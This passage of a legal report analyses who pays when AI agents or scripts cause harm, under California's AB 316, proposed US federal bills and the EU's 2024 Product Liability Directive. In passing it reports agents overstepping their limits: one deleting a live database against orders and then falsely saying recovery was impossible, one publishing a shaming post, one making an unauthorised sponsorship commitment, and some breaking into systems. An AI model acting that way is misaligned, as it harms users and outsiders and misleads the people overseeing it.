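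Yao's own test could classify the attack differently. The test is whether a chain of steps connects the harmful act to the user's goal. The operator wanted the agent's code accepted, and Shambaugh believes the post was meant to shame him into accepting it. That would make the attack an unauthorised means to an authorised end rather than drift. The answer would depend on the agent's log, which the operator controls. Yao would let courts draw conclusions against a party that controlled the logging and failed to keep proper records, but this would help the victim only after they had found that party.

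A larger weakness of the comparison with contractors is that a person injured by a careless contractor can sue the contractor, but nobody can sue MJ Rathbun. Yao would hold the developer liable instead, but existing product law would not compensate Shambaugh for harm to his reputation, and OpenClaw's developers did not sell anything to the operator. Shambaugh could therefore lose his claim against the operator without gaining one against anyone else. DeMott's view that a program cannot go on a frolic is better for him, because the operator remains responsible for a tool that misbehaves.

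The practical part of Yao's proposal is easier to accept. It would require an agent to describe its plan and get confirmation before any act that is irreversible, affects outsiders or has serious financial or legal consequences. A user who knowingly switched off these checks would bear more of the blame, but the developer would still be at fault if a general permission to send replies let the agent publish defamatory claims.

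### When the operator suffers the loss

An agent can also harm the person it works for. Yao recounts a New York Times report about Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) while he slept. He said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. Yao does not think a request for meetings authorises a five-figure commitment. UNCITRAL's model law would still attribute the agent's promise to Heyneman, unless the organisers should have known he did not expect the promise.

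In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to make no further changes without permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. The agent then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, offered a refund and announced that Replit would automatically separate test databases from live ones.

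If Lemkin had run his own script with a mistyped delete command, he would have had only himself to blame. Here he had forbidden the action, but Replit's product let the agent do it anyway. An AI model may fail to follow a written instruction, while a database permission blocks the command whatever the model produces. MJ Rathbun's personality file had the same weakness, because its rule against obnoxious behaviour was only text. Replit's quick change suggests that a safer design was available at a reasonable cost, which would help a customer who had permanently lost data.

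### Caps and indemnities

Such a customer would still face the provider's standard terms, which usually exclude many kinds of loss and cap liability for the rest. The OpenAI terms of use that took effect in December 2024 limited its liability to $100 or what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. Anthropic's 2025 consumer terms had a similar cap, but based on only six months of payments. A person paying $20 a month could therefore recover at most $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic, even if an agent had destroyed data worth $50,000. Companies revise these terms often, and large business customers can negotiate better ones.

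Courts do not enforce every liability cap. California courts will not let a contract limit damages for deliberate harm, and English law does not let a business exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. Neither rule would do much to help someone whose database an agent deleted by accident.

OpenAI's 2024 terms required business customers to indemnify it, meaning to cover its losses, against claims that outsiders brought over the customers' use of the service. Both companies have also promised to defend business customers against some copyright claims over AI output, but those promises would not help a customer sued over a defamatory post or a ruined warehouse.

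None of these terms bind Shambaugh, who agreed to nothing, or the neighbour in the solvent example. If the neighbour proved that the provider's carelessness had ruined $60,000 of stock, the provider would owe the full amount. It could then ask the purchasing firm for reimbursement if the firm had signed an indemnity like OpenAI's. If the neighbour sued only the firm, the firm could try to recover the $60,000 from the provider, but the cap might limit it to a year's fees.

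These terms therefore move much of the cost from providers to operators, who may know far less about how the agent works. This is reasonable for a business that can set spending limits and buy insurance. But it gives a provider little protection against a claim over an agent like MJ Rathbun, because the provider may be unable to collect on an indemnity from an anonymous hobbyist.

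## California's bar on the autonomy defence and the federal bills

Caps and indemnities divide losses between the parties that agreed to them. They do not stop any of those parties from telling an injured outsider that the AI agent acted on its own and nobody else is to blame. California's AB 316 has barred that argument since January 1, 2026, but leaves the rest of liability law unchanged. Members of Congress have proposed bills that would go further and determine who pays and how much fault a victim must prove.

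### The defence that AB 316 removes

The California Assembly approved the final version of AB 316 by 78 votes to 0 (LegiScan, *CA AB316*, 2025), and the governor signed it in October 2025. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, said AI had already coaxed children into harming themselves and called the law "a simple but powerful guardrail" (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025).

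The law is now section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code. Defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The section covers the company that trained a model, the company that built a purchasing agent on it, and the firm that runs the agent. It has no exception for individuals, so it would also cover a hobbyist like the operator of MJ Rathbun.

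Defendants keep their other defences and can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and comparative fault (the share of blame that belongs to someone else). According to the California Legislature's analysis, senators amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify this.

Suppose the solvent order happened in California, and the neighbour sues the purchasing firm for $60,000 of ruined stock. The firm can no longer argue in its defence that the agent, not the firm, chose to order 1,000 drums. But the neighbour still needs a ground for suing, which AB 316 does not supply. The most likely ground is California's general negligence rule, which makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. The neighbour has a good claim if the firm set no limit on order size, as they would have had in 2025, but will probably still lose if the firm was careful.

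The firm could also blame the provider. A jury might find the provider 60 per cent at fault and the firm 40 per cent, but it probably could not assign a share to the agent, because the California Civil Code refers to the fault of a "person or entity". The split would matter mainly to the two companies, since California lets a victim collect all of a financial loss from any defendant who is partly at fault.

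The forbidden argument may be hard to separate from the permitted ones. A firm cannot argue that its agent acted autonomously, but it can argue that no reasonable firm would have expected the agent to mistake a discount threshold for a minimum order. Both arguments rely on much the same facts, but the second is easier to rebut because the neighbour can produce evidence that such agents often misread emails and that the firm should have known this.

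*California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense*, a law firm's commentary published by Mondaq, calls the ban "narrow but targeted". The ban most clearly prevents a defendant from arguing that the agent's decision was an independent event that broke the chain of causation. It would not help a victim who sues under a federal statute such as the CFAA, because federal law determines the defences to those claims.

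### The administration's preference for existing law

President Trump has rejected new AI safeguards, and his administration wants to rely on existing liability laws. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Trump has also said the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand. In September 2026, AI executives signed safety commitments at the White House. Trump called the commitments "morally binding" (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026), a phrase that suggests a victim could not enforce them in court.

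Existing law has worked well in some AI cases. In *Moffatt*, the tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot without needing a new statute. Ryan Clarkson, whose law firm has brought several suits against AI companies, told Axios that consumer-protection and product liability law can handle many of the claims against AI companies. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on September 30, 2026, that state tort law and the FTC's power over unfair practices could both be used to hold AI companies to account. He also praised the common law for adapting to new situations.

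Ohm did not think this was enough. He warned that hacking laws require proof of intent, a standard written for human offenders, and urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told Eastland that it is still unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, and whether users share responsibility for their instructions to the models. Courts could eventually settle these questions, but the Institute for Law & AI told senators in an earlier statement that courts can decide only the cases before them and may be slow to respond.

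The administration often presents the choice as liability or new rules, but the main bills in Congress would also rely on lawsuits and prosecutions. The disagreement is largely about whether current liability law covers enough. The table compares three federal proposals and a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. "Developer" here means the provider.

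| Proposal | Who would pay | What a claimant or prosecutor would have to prove, besides harm |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | The developer, and the operator in limited cases | Careless design or warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a dangerous defect |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | The operator, the developer, or both | Knowledge on the operator's part; missing safeguards on the developer's |
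| CLAIM Act | The developer | No carelessness required |
| Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill | Developers of the most powerful models | No carelessness or defect required, but the harm must be catastrophic |

### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act on September 29, 2025, and it went to the Judiciary Committee (U.S. Senate, *S. 2937*, 2025). Congress had not enacted it by July 2026, according to *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* by the law firm Leake & Andersson.

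The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal claim against their developers. That would end the argument over whether software is a product. The bill also defines a product's design to include "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear in it, so a developer could not easily argue that an unplanned ability was not part of the design.

A victim who alleges careless design would usually have to identify a reasonable alternative that would have reduced the risk. The exception is a design that is "manifestly unreasonable", which the bill does not define, as Leake & Andersson point out. A court could also infer a defect without proof of what went wrong if defects ordinarily cause that kind of accident and other causes do not fully explain it. This would help victims when an AI agent's error cannot be reproduced.

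Another part of the bill imposes strict liability for products in an "unreasonably dangerous" condition, even if the developer took all possible care. The bill is unclear on whether a victim relying on this part must also identify a better design. If courts required one, they would again be weighing risks against precautions, and the claim would be much more like negligence.

The bill's definition of harm includes financial and reputational injury. Product liability law does not currently protect reputation, so the bill could help someone like Shambaugh, although a court would still have to consider free speech. The definition could also cover the cost of cleaning up after a break-in. But the bill's list of who can sue includes only individuals, groups of individuals and government lawyers. The bill defines "person" to include companies but does not use that word in the list, so a company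 like Hugging Face might have no claim, even though the bill's headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer".

Strict liability under the provision also depends on the product's condition "at the time of sale or distribution". A developer whose unreleased model broke into an outside system during a test could argue that it had not sold or distributed the model. A claim for careless design might still succeed.

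Operators, whom the bill calls deployers, would be liable as developers only if they substantially modified the product or deliberately misused it, so carelessness alone would not be enough. The purchasing firm that let its agent buy without a limit did neither, so the neighbour would have to sue the firm under state negligence law. The bill would probably not block that claim, because it overrides state law only where the two conflict. It also allows states to keep stronger protections, so it should not override AB 316.

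An operator would be liable in place of a developer that is insolvent, beyond the court's jurisdiction or otherwise unable to answer for the harm. If the provider of the purchasing agent had gone bankrupt, the firm could owe the full $60,000 for the provider's defective design. According to Durbin and Hawley's official summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, the operator could then seek repayment from the developer. A right to repayment from a bankrupt company is worth little, however. If the provider were solvent and part of the case, the court would have to dismiss the firm from the federal claim.

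The bill would also stop developers from enforcing contract terms that unreasonably limit their liability. Someone whose agent destroyed $50,000 of data would have a strong argument against a $120 liability cap. More controversially, the bill would apply to any suit filed after it became law, even if the harm happened earlier. It would set a four-year limit for bringing a claim.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

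The hacking incidents of 2026 led Hawley to a different approach. On October 1, he and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy announced a bill to make operators and developers liable when AI agents hack computers (Targeted News Service). Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, describes the bill as introduced, but LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, reported that the senators planned to introduce it.

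The bill would amend the CFAA so that both civil claimants and prosecutors could use it. A Taiwanese report, 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, gives the fullest account of the bill's liability standards. Operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking. Developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that the agent was able to hack. The federal attorney general and state attorneys general could prosecute both operators and developers.

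This would remove the main obstacle to a CFAA claim over the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, so it could not deny knowing that they had some ability to hack. The parties would argue about whether OpenAI had taken reasonable precautions, much as they would in a negligence case. A claim against OpenAI as the operator would be harder, because the claimant would need to prove what OpenAI knew about the agents' likely conduct.

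The difference between the two standards would also matter for ordinary users. The Australian who wanted a place in a full fitness class would probably not be liable if he did not know that his agent might hack the booking system. The agent's developer might be liable if it should have known about the agent's skills and did little to restrain them.

Before the announcement, Hawley had described a bill aimed at "reckless" design, according to Roll Call. Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk. The developer standard that 葉 describes could also cover a company that never noticed the risk but should have. That is ordinary negligence in a civil claim, but it is an unusual basis for prison, and Murphy has said that executives could face jail. Judges already read the CFAA narrowly when its meaning is in doubt, as the Ninth Circuit did for Perplexity, and defendants would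 have ample room to dispute which safeguards are "reasonable".

The drafters would also have to address the CFAA's current ban on private suits for negligently designed software, because a claim that a developer left out reasonable safeguards looks much like a claim of negligent design. Unless Congress changed the ban or made an exception, defendants could argue that only prosecutors may use the new standard.

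### Liability without carelessness

On October 7, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act to invite comments before the bill is introduced (Targeted News Service). The proposal would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). According to Stanciuc, developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

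That directly addresses Weil's warning that nobody might be liable for what an AI agent does. Even if the purchasing firm had been careful, the neighbour in the solvent case could claim from the agent's developer without having to identify a missing test or a better design. But the developer would pay for every such accident, however careful it had been, which strengthens Herbosch's warning that too much liability could hold back useful tools.

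The Future of Life Institute's model bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), would impose strict liability only when an AI model causes at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage, or significantly disrupts critical infrastructure. The losses can come from one event or accumulate over 12 months. The institute compares developing the most powerful models to blasting or storing explosives, activities for which courts have long imposed strict liability because care cannot remove the danger. It adds that victims cannot prove carelessness when the evidence is inside the developer's laboratory.

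Only developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would pay under this bill. Operators, ordinary software companies and universities would be exempt. A fixed threshold is easy to apply, but developers keep finding ways to train capable models with less computing, so a dangerous model could fall below it. The bill would probably not cover the break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere, because the reported damage was far too small.

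The Future of Life Institute's (2026) companion bill for smaller harms is based on product liability. It treats the developer as the manufacturer unless someone else substantially and unforeseeably altered the AI model, and divides responsibility according to each company's contribution to the harm. Like AB 316, both model bills rule out the defence that an AI acted on its own.

### Whether a scripted bot counts as AI

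The AI LEAD Act would cover most scripted bots. Its definition of AI includes any software that can make or help make decisions toward a set objective using "algorithmic or computational methods (whether dynamic or static)". The solvent script meets that test, as would Coscia's trading programs. Even a spreadsheet formula that sorts job applicants might qualify. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) also calls the definition broad.

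If the purchasing firm wrote its own script, it would count as a developer, because the bill covers people who code a system for their own use. It could then face a federal claim for careless design if an employee typed 1000 instead of 10. Oddly, if the firm instead bought an AI agent and carelessly let it order without a limit, the federal claim could normally be brought only against the agent's developer.

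AB 316 uses a narrower definition, covering systems that vary in their autonomy and "infer" from their input how to generate an output. A script that orders ten drums on the first of every month does not infer anything, so it probably falls outside the law. That should make little difference to a victim, because a defendant who escaped AB 316 by showing that its program was only a script could hardly then claim that the program had acted autonomously.

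葉 describes the AI agents covered by the Hawley-Murphy bill as systems that carry out tasks autonomously, which suggests that the bill would not cover a fixed script. The CFAA already covers someone who writes a script to break into a computer. Trahan's proposal also targets AI developers' agents, but whether it covers simple scripts would depend on the definition in any final bill. The Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill leaves scripts out because it excludes narrow, single-task tools.

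### Small developers and open models

Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) objects that the AI LEAD Act and another of Hawley's bills "would set American AI and the economy back". At the September hearing, Republican senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed the need to compete with China.

The cost could be hardest on small developers. A large provider can insure itself and spread a $60,000 judgment across millions of customers, but the same judgment might bankrupt a company with three employees. The AI LEAD Act has no exemption for small companies or hobbyists, and it could also hurt a small operator held liable in place of a bankrupt supplier. The Future of Life Institute makes the opposite complaint about present law, that large developers use contracts to shift their liability onto smaller businesses that can neither test nor repair the model. Its bills would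 void those contracts. Congress could protect small developers with a size threshold like the institute's, but people injured by a small company's agent would then still have to rely on existing law.

Developers of open-weight models publish the trained model for anyone to download, so they cannot monitor every copy, withdraw a faulty one or stop users from removing its safeguards. 葉 reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban such models, arguing that they strengthen defences and increase transparency. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks the models may do the opposite.

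Under the AI LEAD Act, the developer of an open model would not be strictly liable for harm caused solely by a substantial modification. But a modification counts as substantial only if the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated it. Anyone who publishes a model today can expect some users to remove its safeguards, so this defence might fail when developers most need it. The Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill would hold developers responsible for foreseeable catastrophes caused by altered versions of their models for five years after release.

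The AI LEAD Act would also affect American companies that run foreign open models. Foreign developers would have to appoint a representative in the United States before offering a model there, but this requirement is hard to enforce when anyone can download the model. If a court could not reach the developer, the American operator would take its place, so a company that chose a free foreign model to save money might take on the developer's liability.

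### Uncertain causation

Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove carelessness, but they would still have to prove causation, and several parties can contribute to what an AI agent does. A rule that makes "the developer" liable leaves unclear whether that means the company that trained the model, the company that built the agent, or both.

Causation is even harder to prove when someone misuses the AI. The Institute for Law & AI warned that existing law may do too little to deter malicious uses of AI, because a court can treat a criminal's decision as breaking the causal link to the developer. AB 316 would not stop a developer from arguing this, since it bars only the defence that the AI acted autonomously. A strict liability statute could expressly keep developers liable for foreseeable misuse, but they would then have to pay for crimes they had tried to prevent.

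A duty of reasonable care would avoid some of that unfairness. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes another discussion draft, the Trump America AI Act, that would require both developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm. Unlike the CLAIM Act, this draft could leave a victim uncompensated if everyone had been careful.

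## The European Union's new product liability rules

The European Union decided in 2024 that software of every kind counts as a product, while Congress is still debating whether AI systems should. Under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), companies that make or import defective software are liable for certain kinds of harm to individuals, even if they took all reasonable care. The directive replaces one from 1985, under which lawyers disputed whether software was a product.

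The new rules apply to products that companies first supply in the EU from 9 December 2026. The original text covered products supplied after 9 December, but the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed this to after 8 December. Earlier products stay under the 1985 rules unless they are substantially modified, which can happen through an update or an AI system's continuous learning. A provider that launched a shopping agent in 2025 and later gave it control of customers' bank accounts might therefore be supplying a new product.

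### Which countries are ready

The directive binds governments, which must write its rules into national law by 9 December 2026. With fewer than four months left, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as having finished. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), bringing the total to at least four of the 27 member states. Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament on 4 December. In the summer, Reed Smith knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

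If a country misses the deadline, a private person harmed there generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company. They would have to rely on existing national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as the law's wording allows. If that failed, they might be able to claim compensation from the state for its delay, but few people would do that over lost files.

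### Scripts and AI agents are both products

Under the directive, software is a product whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. This includes both AI agents and simple scripts, such as one that orders solvent every month. European courts therefore cannot follow the Hangzhou court, which classified a chatbot app as a service and refused to apply strict liability.

Information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not defective merely because its health column gave harmful advice. A chatbot's provider could argue that a wrong answer is also only information, but that argument would not help the provider of an agent that deletes a file, because the harm comes from running the program.

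The directive also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Supplying software in exchange for personal data usually counts as commercial. OpenClaw's developers could rely on the exemption if they had no commercial purpose. A company that builds exempt software into a paid agent is still liable for the software's defects.

### Who has to pay

The main defendant is the manufacturer, which can be the company that developed the software or one that sells it under its own brand. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company that puts its name on an AI agent therefore counts as a manufacturer. The maker of a defective component is also liable if the manufacturer built the component into the product or agreed to its inclusion. The language model inside an agent would probably be a component. The victim can claim full compensation from either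 company, and the two can then divide the cost between them.

If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If neither exists, a company that stores and ships the product can be liable. Distributors are liable only if they cannot name one of these companies, or their own supplier, within a month of the victim's request.

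Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and supplies it or puts it into service also becomes a manufacturer. Unless product safety rules set a different test, a substantial modification must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's risk assessment did not foresee, and must also create or increase a danger. Januschewsky expects this rule to cover businesses that copy an open-source project, rebuild it and sell the result.

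Manufacturers cannot use contract terms to limit what they owe the victim. The liability caps in AI companies' terms of use, which might limit a customer's compensation to $120, would have no effect on these claims.

### Which losses count

Only individuals can recover under the directive, and only for three kinds of damage. The first is death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. The second is damage to property, unless the victim used the property exclusively for work or it was the defective product itself. The third is the loss or corruption of data, but any professional use of the data rules out compensation. Someone who uses a laptop for both work and family life can therefore recover for damage to the laptop, but not for the loss of a spreadsheet used for both.

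The neighbour in the solvent example would recover nothing under these rules, because the ruined stock was business property. If the leaking solvent burned one of the neighbour's employees, that employee could claim. Purely financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy are not grounds for a claim on their own, so the rules would not cover Moffatt's air fare or Mobley's job rejections. National laws on contract and fault still apply to all of these losses.

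### Proving a defect and its effects

The claimant must prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred, and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect or the law requires. Courts consider its design, its instructions and its foreseeable uses. A warning does not make a dangerous product safe, so a provider could not escape liability by stating in its terms that its agent sometimes deletes things.

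The level of safety the public is entitled to expect from an AI agent is hard to define, because even a good agent makes mistakes. A court might accept that an agent will sometimes misread an email but still expect it to ask before doing something irreversible. That approach would resemble American design-defect law, although the claimant would not formally have to identify a better design. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects that courts will have to work out when software errors justify compensation.

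The company will often hold much of the evidence. Once a claimant presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within the limits of what is necessary and proportionate. The court can also require the company to present it in an understandable form, and can restrict who sees trade secrets. Legal privilege still applies, so a company could try to withhold test results, as Workday did, but Reed Smith notes that many EU countries do not extend privilege to in-house lawyers.

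Courts must presume that a product was defective in any of the following situations:

- The company fails to disclose relevant evidence after the claimant has made a plausible case.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage. This includes lacking a legally required means of logging what it does.
- The damage resulted from an obvious malfunction in normal or foreseeable use. The directive's example is a glass bottle that explodes.

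If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court must also presume causation.

Another presumption is likely to matter most for AI agents. If, even after disclosure, the technology's complexity makes it excessively difficult for claimants to prove the defect or the causal link, they only have to show that the defect or the link is likely. The directive's preamble gives machine learning as an example of such complexity, and states that claimants need not explain how an AI system works to show that they face these "excessive difficulties".

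How much the presumption helps claimants depends on the country. Many European courts require a high degree of probability in civil cases. There, a claimant who shows a 60 per cent chance that an agent was defective might lose under the ordinary standard but win under the relaxed one, if "likely" means more likely than not. In Ireland, where civil claimants already win on a balance of probabilities, the presumption would add much less. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden have proposed wording less demanding than "excessive difficulties", which may conflict with the directive.

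The company can rebut any of these presumptions, for example by producing a log that shows the customer deleted the files.

### Learning, updates and the remaining defences

The directive requires courts to consider a product's ability to learn after sale when they assess its safety. According to the preamble, makers should stay liable when a product they designed to be capable of "unexpected behaviour" harms someone. A provider could not defend itself by saying that its agent had learned dangerous behaviour from a customer's emails.

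Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after they supplied the product. They lose this defence if the defect comes from something within their control, such as the software, an update, or the lack of an update needed for safety. A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. The provider of a cloud-based agent can change it at any time, so it could rarely use the defence. The seller of a script that customers download once and that cannot be updated could use the defence more easily. A script that updates itself would be treated like the AI agent, because the legal test is whether the manufacturer has control.

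The directive does not require companies to provide updates, and releasing a safer version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective. For example, Replit separated its customers' test and live databases after its agent deleted a database, but that change alone would not have proved a defect.

A manufacturer can also rely on the development risk defence if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the product was under its control. The standard is the most advanced accessible knowledge, not what the company knew. A provider might argue that nobody could have predicted the exact chain of reasoning that led its agent to delete a folder. A claimant could answer that the defect was the lack of a confirmation step, and that researchers and customers had been reporting unwanted deletions since at least 2025.

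Countries may remove this defence, within limits. Finland's draft law omits it, while Germany and eight other countries have chosen to keep it, in some cases with exceptions (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*).

A third party's wrongdoing does not reduce what a manufacturer owes for a defective product. If a criminal hid an instruction in an email and an insecure agent followed it, the agent's maker would still owe the victim full compensation. A court may award less if the victim was careless, for instance by ignoring a safety update.

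### An agent deletes the family photos

Suppose a woman in Hamburg subscribes to a household AI agent in January 2027. A French company supplies the agent under its own brand, and it runs on an American company's model. She asks it to free up space on her laptop and to book a holiday flat for August. The agent permanently deletes a folder of family photos and some files from her freelance work. It then books her a non-refundable flat for April at a cost of €1,200. A specialist charges €900 to recover most of the photos.

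| Loss | Can she recover it under the directive? |
|---|---|
| €900 for recovering the photos | Yes |
| Distress over the photos that are gone for good | Probably not in Germany, unless it made her ill |
| The deleted work files | No, because she used them professionally |
| €1,200 for the flat | No, because the loss is purely financial |

The directive covers financial losses that follow from deleting the photos, but lets each country decide whether to compensate emotional ones. German law generally limits compensation for emotional losses to cases like injury to a person's body or health. If nobody could have recovered the photos, she might receive almost nothing, because family photos have hardly any market value. She would also have no claim if she could download free copies from an online backup.

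She can sue the French company as the manufacturer. If she had asked the agent to remove only duplicates and it erased the originals, a court might find an obvious malfunction and presume a defect. The company has a better argument if she only told the agent to free up space, since deleting files is one way to do that. She could then ask for the agent's log, the company's test results and earlier complaints. If they showed that the agent could delete whole folders without confirmation, she could argue that the design was unsafe. Lost files are a typical result of such a defect, so the court would presume causation.

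She could also sue the American company if its model was defective and made the agent unsafe. The American company would have a defence if the French company's design of the agent caused the problem, for example by leaving out a confirmation step.

The directive does not help her with the flat. She could sue the French company for breach of contract, but its terms might limit that claim. Her bank might also refuse to refund her. ActuIA reports that in the United States, JPMorgan Chase warned in October 2026 that customers who give an agent their login details would bear the resulting losses.

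If a scripted bot had done the same things, she could recover the same losses. Suppose the French company sold a clean-up program with a fixed rule that deletes any file nobody has opened for five years, and a booking script that confused April with August. She would have no model supplier to sue, but the defect would be much easier to prove, because an expert could read the rule or run the program on a copy of the laptop. She would hardly need the presumption for complex technology, and the company could not plausibly say the defect was undiscoverable. If she had written the script herself, she would have nobody to sue.

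### The business that only uses the agent

The directive holds manufacturers and suppliers liable, and a business that only uses an AI agent is usually neither. Januschewsky gives the example of a tax adviser who drafts client letters with ChatGPT. The adviser is responsible for mistakes in the letters under the ordinary rules rather than the directive. In the solvent case, the burned employee could sue the agent's provider without proving carelessness, but a claim against the purchasing firm would depend on national law.

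Those laws differ. In Germany, the employee would generally have to prove that the firm was careless. French law can make people strictly liable for damage caused by a thing in their custody, but lawyers disagree about whether software counts as a thing.

An operator can become a manufacturer by substantially modifying an agent, for instance by retraining it for a dangerous job its maker never considered. Choosing among the maker's settings would rarely count as a substantial modification.

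A firm that wrote its own purchasing script might be strictly liable to the burned employee, while a firm that bought an AI agent would not be. The directive's definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, and a product can enter service when a business first uses it. But the preamble's examples of products that enter service this way are lifts, machinery and medical devices, so courts may not extend the rule to office software. Januschewsky assumes that the directive does not cover tools a business builds and uses only internally.

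### The proposal that the Commission withdrew

The European Commission had planned to help victims sue operators too. In September 2022 it proposed the AI Liability Directive, which covered fault-based claims. Victims would still have had to show that someone was careless, but courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases, courts would also have presumed that the carelessness led to the AI system's harmful output. If the purchasing firm had skipped the testing its supplier recommended, a court might have presumed that this caused the misread email.

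The proposal also covered losses that product liability leaves out, such as harm to businesses and purely financial loss, wherever national law compensated them. But it applied only to AI, so it would not have helped the victim of a scripted bot. A study for the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* file recommended in September 2024 that the EU turn the proposal into a regulation on software liability, which could have removed that difference.

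In February 2025, the Commission decided to withdraw the proposal. Sasdelli's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* attributes this to disagreement among stakeholders and calls for simpler digital rules. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the aim was to make Europe more competitive by cutting red tape, and the EU denied acting under pressure from the Trump administration (Kowatek's *Europe denies dropping AI liability rules under pressure from Trump*).

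Opponents also considered the proposal unnecessary. A Liberal member of the European Parliament said there was "no known case" that existing law would not cover, according to Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*. Representatives of technology companies told Euronews (2025) that the new product liability rules already dealt with the issue.

The companies' argument is only partly right, because those rules do not cover careless operators or purely financial losses. The Liberal member's argument is better, since national fault laws apply to operators whatever technology they use. But a right to sue is of little use to a victim who cannot prove what went wrong inside an AI agent, and the proposal was meant to solve that problem.

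Axel Voss, the German conservative who was steering the proposal through Parliament, warned of a "Wild West approach" that would benefit only large technology companies. He told Euronews (2025) that 27 different national systems would suffocate European start-ups. The proposal would have reduced the differences between those systems only slightly, because it left each country to decide what counts as fault and allowed countries to keep rules more favourable to victims.

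One of Voss's aides made the more practical argument in Simmons & Simmons' *AI Liability Directive* that liability rules apply after harm occurs, so companies would not have had to change their designs or meet new requirements in advance. They would probably have needed insurance, but the aide cited a Commission figure that 85 per cent of products and services sold in the EU are already insured. The figure does not show what it would cost to insure an AI agent, whose risks insurers know much less about.

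The break-ins by AI developers' agents in 2026 revived the argument. In October, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new AI liability law, while the centre-right said that the EU's AI Act was enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants the law to cover the testing and development of AI. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute similarly told Jahangir (2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*) that neither people nor European businesses are fully protected when large AI companies run harmful experiments.

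The new product liability rules would not have helped Hugging Face, because it is a company and OpenAI was still testing the agents. The AI Act can help individuals claim under these rules, because a court can presume that a product was defective if it breached the Act's safety rules, but the Act does not itself compensate victims. The EU has since weakened the AI Act and postponed a central part of it, so claimants will have fewer safety rules to rely on at first.

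## Time limits for bringing a claim

Most claims have a limitation period, and a victim who starts proceedings after it ends can lose even a good claim under any of these laws. The period is usually the same whether a scripted bot or an AI agent caused the harm, but the evidence in a case about an AI agent may disappear long before the period ends.

### When the clock starts

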